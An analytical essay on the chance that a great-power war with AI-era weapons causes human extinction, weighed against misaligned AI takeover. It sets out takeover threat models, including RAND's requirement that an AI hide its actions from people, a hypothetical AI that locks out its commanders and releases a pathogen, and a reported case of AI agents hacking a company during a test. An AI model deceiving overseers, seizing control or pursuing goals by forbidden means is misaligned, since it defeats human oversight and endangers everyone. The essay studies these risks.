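*How bad could a war get?* (Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, 2022) reviews six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths. Their estimates of α range from 1.35 to 1.74. The table shows how much this range matters, assuming for simplicity that every curve starts at 1,000 deaths.

| α | Chance that one war kills 8 billion | Chance over 50 wars |
|---|---|---|
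| 1.35 (lowest estimate) | 1 in 260 | 17% |
| 1.51 (matches Braumoeller) | 1 in 3,300 | 1.5% |
| 1.60 (average estimate) | 1 in 14,000 | 0.4% |
| 1.74 (highest estimate) | 1 in 130,000 | 0.04% |

The risk over 50 wars differs by a factor of more than 400 between the top and bottom rows, although all four values of α come from reasonable readings of similar data. An extinction-level war would be 30 to 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, depending on whether one counts deaths as a share of the population or in absolute numbers. We have no data on wars close to that size.

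Wars may not follow a power law. Only two of the studies tried other curves, and both found that alternatives also fit well. One is the lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, making the very largest wars less likely. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky compared the 13 largest wars with the full set and concluded that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggest that the public presses harder for peace as a war draws in more people, and that governments can manage only so many allies, fronts and supply lines.

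Clare and Rani Martin do not find either explanation fully convincing. Both also apply much better to armies than to these weapons. A missile exchange could be over before the public had time to object, and a pathogen can spread without supply lines.

Two other flaws make the estimate too low. About a third of the wars in the database took place before 1900, when no army had a weapon that could threaten all of humanity. The database also leaves out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would mean extinction, and the chance of that on Braumoeller's curve would be about 1 in 2,300 per war. Counting civilians changes the estimate little compared with the uncertainty about α.

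A later analysis, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, looks at the share of the world's population that war kills each year instead of the deaths in each war, and finds a far lower risk. Clare objected that this approach implies only a 1 in 15 trillion chance of an extinction-level war each year, which he thought must be wrong. He was right to object, because no statistical model of war deserves that much trust. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. That possibility alone would make the risk about 1,500 times as high as the model implies.

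Clare's own estimates have moved down somewhat. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, he gave a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War by 2100 and a 0.1% to 1% chance of an extinction-level one. In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, he calls the 1.5% from Braumoeller's curve too high and settles on 0.025% to 1% this century. The bottom of that range comes from a different method, which takes the 0.005% risk from nuclear escalation and assumes about the same risk from each of four other sources: biological weapons, AI, conventional war, and weapons not yet invented. It is a rough guess, and past wars cannot make it much more precise.

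Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours made the most basic objection, that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. That is surely right about the fighting, but whether the deaths would also stop depends on the weapon and where the survivors are.

### Where the last survivors would be

Michael Vermeer, who led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A war would have to kill 99.99996% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave only 3,000. This threshold is not exact, since survivors scattered in tiny groups might never meet, but a war would still have to kill nearly everyone to cause extinction.

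Different refuges protect people from different things.

| Refuge | Protects best against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote islands and isolated villages | Blast and contagious disease | Few people, and some depend on imported food or fuel |
| Submarines at sea | Almost anything at first | Food for about three months |
| Public shelters, such as Switzerland's | Blast and fallout | Supplies for weeks rather than years |
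| Neutral farming countries, such as New Zealand | Blast and the worst of the cold | Ships, aircraft and refugees can bring disease |
| Antarctic research stations | Attack and disease | No farming |

Submarines and shelters mostly offer temporary protection. Their occupants survive only if they can return to somewhere safe to live that still has food. Islands and neutral countries matter more because people there can feed themselves for generations.

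Isolation has worked before. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports to keep out influenza and reported no deaths from it. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

The number of refuges matters as well as their quality. Suppose there were 100 isolated groups, each large enough to rebuild a population and each with an independent 5% chance of surviving. The chance that all of them would die is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If there were also a 10% chance that the weapon would defeat every refuge in the same way, the chance of extinction would rise to about 10.5%, nearly all of it from that single possibility. Whether a weapon could kill everyone therefore depends mainly on whether one cause could reach every refuge, and much less on how many people it kills in cities.

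### What each weapon would need

Nuclear explosions cover too little ground to kill everyone, so the last survivors would have to die from the effects on the climate. A 100-kiloton explosion flattens ordinary houses across roughly 30 square kilometres. If each of today's 12,187 warheads did the same, together they would flatten an area about the size of Germany, less than 0.3% of the world's land. A nuclear winter would reach much further, but even the worst one modelled leaves Australia able to feed itself. To cause extinction, the winter would have to be much worse than the models predict, or states would have to attack countries that had stayed out of the war. After a ceasefire, the cold would continue to kill people for years before it faded.

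To kill everyone, a pathogen that spreads only between people would have to reach every refuge before anyone there knew of the danger, and then kill practically everyone it infected. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's population would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. A ceasefire would not stop an epidemic, though it would help governments share information and deliver protective equipment. Isolated groups could outlast a disease that infects only people, since it would disappear once everyone who had it had died or recovered. If the pathogen could also live in animals, people who left isolation years later might still catch it.

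Drones could kill the last survivors only if someone kept sending them. An attacker would have to find each group, move drones within range, and keep factories and charging stations running for months. Most drones could not reach a submerged submarine or a sealed shelter. The attacks would normally stop when the attacking government gave up or collapsed. They might continue if people lost control of an automated military that could maintain itself, but nobody has built one.

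A persistent organism could reach the last survivors without an attacker's help. If mirror bacteria behaved as some biologists fear, wind, water and animals could carry them to places that no infected person had visited, and the bacteria would still be there when people left their shelters. Remote villages, which are among the safest places in an ordinary pandemic, might be among the most dangerous because survival could require filtered air, uncontaminated food and effective drugs, and only an industrial society can produce all of these. Ending the war would free scientists to work on the problem, but it would not remove the bacteria.

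Nobody knows whether the organism could thrive in so many environments. If it could, it would be the only weapon considered here that might reasonably be given a 10% chance of defeating every refuge at once.

### RAND's study of extinction from AI

Vermeer's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), examines these obstacles from the point of view of an attacker who wants to kill everyone. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

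The RAND researchers first considered nuclear war. An AI might cause one if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people in charge, or if it took control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the report's finding that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Vermeer writes that even if the AI aimed every warhead at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. But a disaster smaller than the asteroid impact might also kill everyone, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

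The finding on pathogens was less definite. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that AI could help them spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way. By then the power stations and data centres it needed would probably have stopped working, because the people who ran them would be dead. The team did not say whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

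The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to the team's hypothesis, although it is unclear what AI would contribute.

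This finding shows that human extinction is physically possible with existing technology, but it is weak evidence that a war would cause it. Such gases would not help a country win a war, and other countries would have time to notice and stop their release.

According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction in any of the scenarios: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions from people or persuade them to help, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. RAND concludes that extinction is not plausible in these scenarios unless someone is trying to cause it. Governments in a great-power war would not normally have that aim, since they fight to win. The conclusion is weaker for a persistent organism, which could keep killing people after an accident or a limited attack even if no one intended extinction.

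The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND examined, and could hire people to do physical work instead of waiting for capable robots. Its main argument was that whoever takes control of humanity can kill the survivors later, by any method and at any speed. Its example was the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people.

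The Observatory is right that an attacker could take control without first killing most people. But a human government that had won a war would have no reason to exterminate everyone, including its own population. The argument for extinction is therefore stronger for a takeover by a hostile AI than for a war between states.

### Several weapons at once

A great power at war would probably use more than one kind of weapon. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, Maas and colleagues call for more research on combining AI with weapons as destructive as nuclear ones. The RAND report suggests that if an attacker released a pathogen and then fired nuclear weapons at any remaining population centres, the pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people.

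That combination could kill people the pathogen alone would miss, because warheads can destroy a town that has shut its borders to keep the disease out. But the attacker would need to know where the survivors were and still have working missiles and crews after its own society had collapsed. It would also have to want to kill people who posed no threat. Otherwise, the warheads would fall on the warring countries' cities, where the pathogen would already be killing the most people.

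Combining weapons raises the death toll much faster than it raises the chance of extinction. If a disaster killed 90% of people, and a second killed 90% of the rest, 82 million would still be alive. After six such disasters, there would be about 8,200 survivors, which might be enough for a recovery. Killing 90% would also get harder each time, since the survivors would increasingly be people whom the earlier disasters could not reach. For example, a second pathogen might kill people who were resistant to the first, but an island that kept out one disease by turning ships away could keep out the other in the same way.

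Some combinations of weapons would work against each other. A nuclear war would ground most aircraft and stop most ships, which would make it harder for a pathogen to reach the Southern Hemisphere. But hunger would also weaken people's resistance to disease, and refugees from a nuclear winter would crowd into the places that still had food.

A nuclear war combined with a persistent organism would be the most likely to leave people no refuge. The organism would threaten the remote communities that a nuclear war would mostly spare, and the nuclear war would destroy much of the industry that people might need to protect themselves from the organism. Nobody would have to hunt down survivors. But nobody has made such an organism, so this possibility is more a reason to prevent mirror bacteria than to expect a war to cause extinction.

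### Extinction long after the war

Survivors might also die out in a later catastrophe, as the RAND report warns. Martin's study of AI misuse has a separate category, "decay", for failures that make extinction more likely without a single destructive war. One reader, replying to *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, pointed out that people who had permanently lost modern technology could not deflect an asteroid, but thought such a loss fairly unlikely.

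Natural disasters would probably add little to the risk of extinction unless recovery took a very long time. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, nearly all of them without industry. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is probably lower. Even at that rate, a 1,000-year recovery would add less than one percentage point to the chance of extinction. However, survivors of a war with these weapons could face dangers that early humans did not, such as an engineered disease that still circulated in animals.

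## How much weight such a war deserves against misaligned takeover

Most discussion of existential risk from AI is about misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humanity. Some researchers think great-power war gets too little attention by comparison. They could be right even if takeover is the bigger danger, depending on how much bigger it is and how much people already do about each.

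### The case that war gets too little attention

Martin calls war the biggest threat in his study of AI misuse. He rates AI-driven wars as highly severe and moderately plausible. He thinks a stable worldwide dictatorship is less plausible and a gradual decay of society would do less harm. But he deliberately leaves misaligned takeover out of the study, so he ranks war only against other kinds of misuse.

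*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covered both war and takeover. The questions went to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance in August 2020 (Martin gives the date as 2019), and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Three scenarios were forms of AI takeover, and the others were war, misuse outside such a war, and "other scenarios".

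The median respondent attributed 50% of the risk from AI to the three takeover scenarios combined. The median for war was between 10% and 12.5%, a fifth to a quarter of the share for takeover. The other named scenarios each had a median in the same range, and "other" had a median of 20%. These shares are not probabilities that the disaster happens. If AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a 10% share for war means a 1% chance of a catastrophe through war.

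The best evidence that researchers neglect war comes from comparing it with a takeover scenario in which a single AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The two had similar median estimates, but Clarke and colleagues say the takeover scenario had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios.

The respondents were very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6. Martin reports this as 2 out of 7, which makes it sound slightly lower. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. The respondents were specialists in AI, not war, and they answered more than six years ago. Martin adds up war, misuse and "other" to get about 40% for disasters without a takeover, but this is too high because some of the "other" scenarios were variations on takeover.

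Martin also cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as putting about 40% of the probability of non-takeover catastrophe on more destructive wars or terrorism. Christiano's 2023 estimates roughly support this. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 22 percentage points of this, and the other 24 included 9 (37.5% of the 24) for most people dying in some other way.

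However, Christiano gave war and terrorism only as examples of what might kill most people, and he gave no separate figure for war. The 9 points are also just a fifth of his total. He described all these numbers as rough guesses that changed from day to day.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at about 12%, half from loss of control and half from everything else. It urges Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to do more about nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. The second half of the risk includes disasters other than war, so the estimate doesn't imply that war is as dangerous as takeover.

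### Why takeover is more likely to be permanent

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would create three risks: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. The paper says loss of control "could be far worse" than the other two. It gives no probabilities, so this judgement covers only how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is.

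That judgement is reasonable because governments normally stop killing when a war ends, while a misaligned AI in control of the world might have no reason to stop. It could harm people without hating them, simply by using resources they need. A group that could outlast a pandemic by staying on an island might not be able to outlast the AI.

The difference is clearest in the last step of a calculation by Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

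- 65% that it becomes feasible by 2070 to build AI that can plan and act strategically
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build it
- 40% that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage
- 40% that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity
- 95% that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe

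The product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The last factor is so high because permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe almost by definition. A war that killed billions would probably not be one, because the survivors could rebuild.

The gap is narrower if we count deaths, because an AI could take control and leave many people alive. Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22%, but the chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years at only 11%. He put the chance of most people dying in some other way at 9%. He treated most people dying as roughly equivalent to extinction, though he acknowledged that this was imprecise. We think the equivalence is wrong for most of the weapons in this debate, because so many people would be hard to reach.

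### Whether the weapons or takeover would come first

Some of the worst weapons might require AI so advanced that it could also take over. Martin partly concedes this. He doubts that AI used only as a tool could greatly speed up fundamental breakthroughs without reaching the point where his "gut feeling" is that misalignment becomes the main concern. He adds that this is not strictly impossible and that the question needs more research.

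The possibility that AI takes over before anyone can use the new weapons doesn't by itself make war unimportant. If the chance of that is 10%, the risk from war falls by only a tenth, because the weapons still exist in the other 90% of cases. Only people who think takeover is close to certain can ignore war for this reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, which would leave very little risk for war to add. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero.

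A more serious objection to giving such a war much weight is that highly advanced AI might also prevent it. If people kept control of an AI capable of taking over, they could probably use it to strengthen their defences and monitor treaties, so the most dangerous period for war might be short. If the chance of a great-power war starting is 2% a year, it is about 10% over five years, compared with 38% over the 24 years to 2050. Shortening the dangerous period to five years would therefore cut the risk by about three-quarters, unless competition over AI made war much more likely during those years.

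Weapons that need less advanced AI would lengthen the window for such a war before AI could take over the world. The Soviet Union worked on contagious weapons without modern AI, and Ukraine and Russia already make millions of drones. AI could make such weapons more dangerous well before it was capable of a takeover. This argument is good for mass death but weaker for extinction, because mirror bacteria, the weapon most likely to reach every refuge, still need major scientific advances.

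Takeover might not be distant either. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. As evidence, they cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The incident was far from a world takeover, but it shows that AI can pursue a goal in forbidden ways long before it reaches superintelligence.

### How likely a great-power war is

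80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. Over the past 500 years there have been about two such wars per century, which works out to a 2% chance each year. If that rate still held, the chance of at least one over the next 80 years would be about 80%.

The rate of great-power war may have fallen, though. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, and if the risk had stayed at 2% a year, there would have been only a 20% chance of going 80 years without such a war. Nuclear deterrence may explain the peace, but so may trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy.

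The long peace is some evidence that the yearly risk of great-power war fell after 1945. Suppose you start with even odds that the risk stayed at 2% or fell to 0.5%. Eighty years of peace had a 67% chance at the lower rate and a 20% chance at the higher one, so you should now be about 77% confident in the lower rate. The chance of a great-power war by 2050 is then about 18%, roughly half the 80,000 Hours estimate. The 18% figure depends heavily on the choice of 0.5%, for which we have no good evidence.

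AI could raise the risk again by tempting a fearful state to strike early. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so both sides might think they could win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it.

But they also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but may also make governments careless about losing control of AI.

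These considerations don't settle whether the true figure is closer to one in three or one in six. Either way, most great-power wars would be far smaller than a nuclear war. 80,000 Hours thinks the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties.

### Putting numbers into the chain

The table puts numbers into the four-link chain from the first section, using a one-in-three chance of war by 2050. All the other inputs are illustrative.

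| Case | War | Weapon exists | Use at scale | Everyone dies | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower inputs, any new weapon | 1/3 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Higher inputs, any new weapon | 1/3 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Contagious pathogen | 1/3 | 100% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Persistent organism, such as mirror bacteria | 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.02% |

The second result is 28 times the first, although no input changes by more than a factor of four. The chance that everyone dies quadruples, the chance of use triples, and the chance that the weapon exists rises by a factor of 2.3.

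The last input matters even more in practice than this comparison suggests. Reasonable people could put the chance that a weapon kills everyone at 0.1% or at 20%, which changes the result by a factor of 200, while raising the chance of war from 10% to 50% would multiply it by only five. The chance of use is also very uncertain. Replacing the 30% in the second row with the 2% that the first section used for a new weapon would cut the result from 1.4% to about 0.09%.

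Another weakness of the first two rows is that they don't specify a weapon. The same weapon has to satisfy every step, so it would be a mistake to combine a high chance of existing from pathogens with a high chance of killing everyone from mirror bacteria. The last two rows give each weapon its own inputs, and the total is about 0.02%. These inputs are guesses too, but we find them easier to defend than the 1.4%.

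This is lower than the 80,000 Hours estimate of a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe over the next century. That estimate covers a longer period, every kind of weapon, and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Its top end is 40 times its bottom end, so it gives little guidance on whether war is a minor or major risk.

### What forecasters say about each danger

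In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants exchanged arguments for months and predicted the chance of various disasters by 2100. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

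*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The table shows its results and the other main estimates.

| Forecaster | Period | AI | War or its weapons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Next 100 years | 10% | Nuclear war 0.1%, engineered pandemics 3.3% | Existential catastrophe |
| Tournament superforecasters | By 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear weapons 0.074%, engineered pathogens 0.01% | Extinction |
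| Tournament experts, each on their own subject | By 2100 | 3% | Nuclear weapons 0.55%, engineered pathogens 1% | Extinction |
| Carlsmith | By 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% | No estimate | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | No limit | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | No estimate | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment |
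| Christiano | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% | 9% for all causes other than takeover | Takeover for AI, most people dying for the rest |
| 80,000 Hours | Next 100 years | No estimate | 0.05% to 2% | Existential catastrophe directly due to war |

Estimates for war and AI are more informative when compared within a row. Comparing one person's estimate for war with another's for AI would be misleading, because someone who is generally pessimistic will give high numbers for both. In every row that has both, the estimate for AI is higher. Ord's estimate for AI is about three times his combined figure for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' is between four and five times theirs, and the experts' is about twice theirs. (Adding medians is only approximate.) The risk from war alone must be smaller still, because the combined figures also include terrorism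 and peacetime accidents.

The tournament also asked about events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters reversed their extinction ranking here, giving nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing such an event by 2100 and AI about 2%. The experts still put AI ahead, at 12% to 8%. So whether war deserves more weight than AI depends partly on whether we care most about extinction or about the number of deaths.

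Small changes in wording also have large effects. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely it was that humans would be unable to control AI and that this would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the risk covered by the first, so its answer should not be higher. At least one of these medians is therefore a poor guide to what the researchers would think on reflection.

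Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median answer of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from that survey. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it, so we give this figure little weight.

Public statements are even harder to compare with estimates for war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as giving 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Both statements are broad enough to include an AI-enabled war, so it would make no sense to subtract a war estimate from either figure or to compare them as if they covered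 separate risks.

### One disaster under three headings

Imagine that the United States and China go to war over Taiwan. One government has given an AI system control of its weapons, including a pathogen that the government built in secret. The AI concludes that its orders require it to stay in control, locks out its commanders and releases the pathogen. This is a war because two states are fighting, misuse because a government built a biological weapon, and a misaligned takeover because an AI seized control against its makers' wishes.

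Forecasters need a rule for classifying this disaster to avoid counting it three times. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to count a catastrophe as war only if people deliberately caused it and it would not have happened without AI. They excluded such wars from misuse, but acknowledge that their scenarios may still have overlapped. They also meant to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time, and at least one respondent was unsure whether to count it. Some of war's share in the survey may therefore have nothing to do with new weapons.

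A made-up example shows the size of the problem. Out of 1,000 possible futures, suppose 20 include a catastrophic war, 30 include catastrophic misuse and 100 include a takeover. Ten futures have both war and misuse, eight have both war and takeover, six have both misuse and takeover, and four of these have all three. Adding the headings gives 150 futures, or 15%. The number of different futures that end in disaster is

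20 + 30 + 100 − 10 − 8 − 6 + 4 = 130

so the true risk is 13%. War is involved in 20 futures but is the only heading in just six. Someone could honestly report the risk from war as 2% or as 0.6%.

Ord suggested that it is better to ask how much of the total risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He guessed about a tenth. Since he put the total risk at one in six, that is about 1.7%, far more than the 0.1% he gave nuclear war. The larger figure includes the ways the threat of war makes other disasters more likely, such as by driving countries to build dangerous weapons or neglect AI safety.

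Rendall and colleagues also describe how an AI race would make war more likely by creating fear and uncertainty, and takeover more likely by taking time and money away from safety research. Easing the rivalry would therefore reduce both risks. This seems to us a stronger reason to pay attention to great-power conflict than the chance that a war itself kills everyone.

### Why a small risk can still deserve work

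A 0.05% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is 4.1 million expected deaths. Wars that leave survivors could add more. In the first row of the chain, the chance that someone uses the weapon at scale is 1%. If its use would kill a billion people on average, the expected toll is 10 million. Governments spend large sums to prevent far fewer deaths.

How much effort a danger deserves also depends on what the effort can achieve. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10% and the chance of a catastrophic war is 1%. Removing a hundredth of the takeover risk would then be as valuable as removing a tenth of the war risk, since either would reduce the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

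On this test, the case for more work on war in general is mixed. 80,000 Hours says that war is much less neglected than some other major risks, because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it, and that reducing the risk seems very difficult. It sees more promise in narrower work, such as training people who understand both AI and great-power relations. Martin adds that researchers can more easily study the danger from a specific weapon than predict, for instance, whether AI propaganda would favour dictators.

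Some measures would reduce one danger but increase the other. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a strong lead in AI, partly so that it could slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States succeeded. They also doubt that an American government would use its lead for safety.

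Sharing safety research has fewer drawbacks, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for aligning AI in the same way, and think this would also signal that a country did not want a race.
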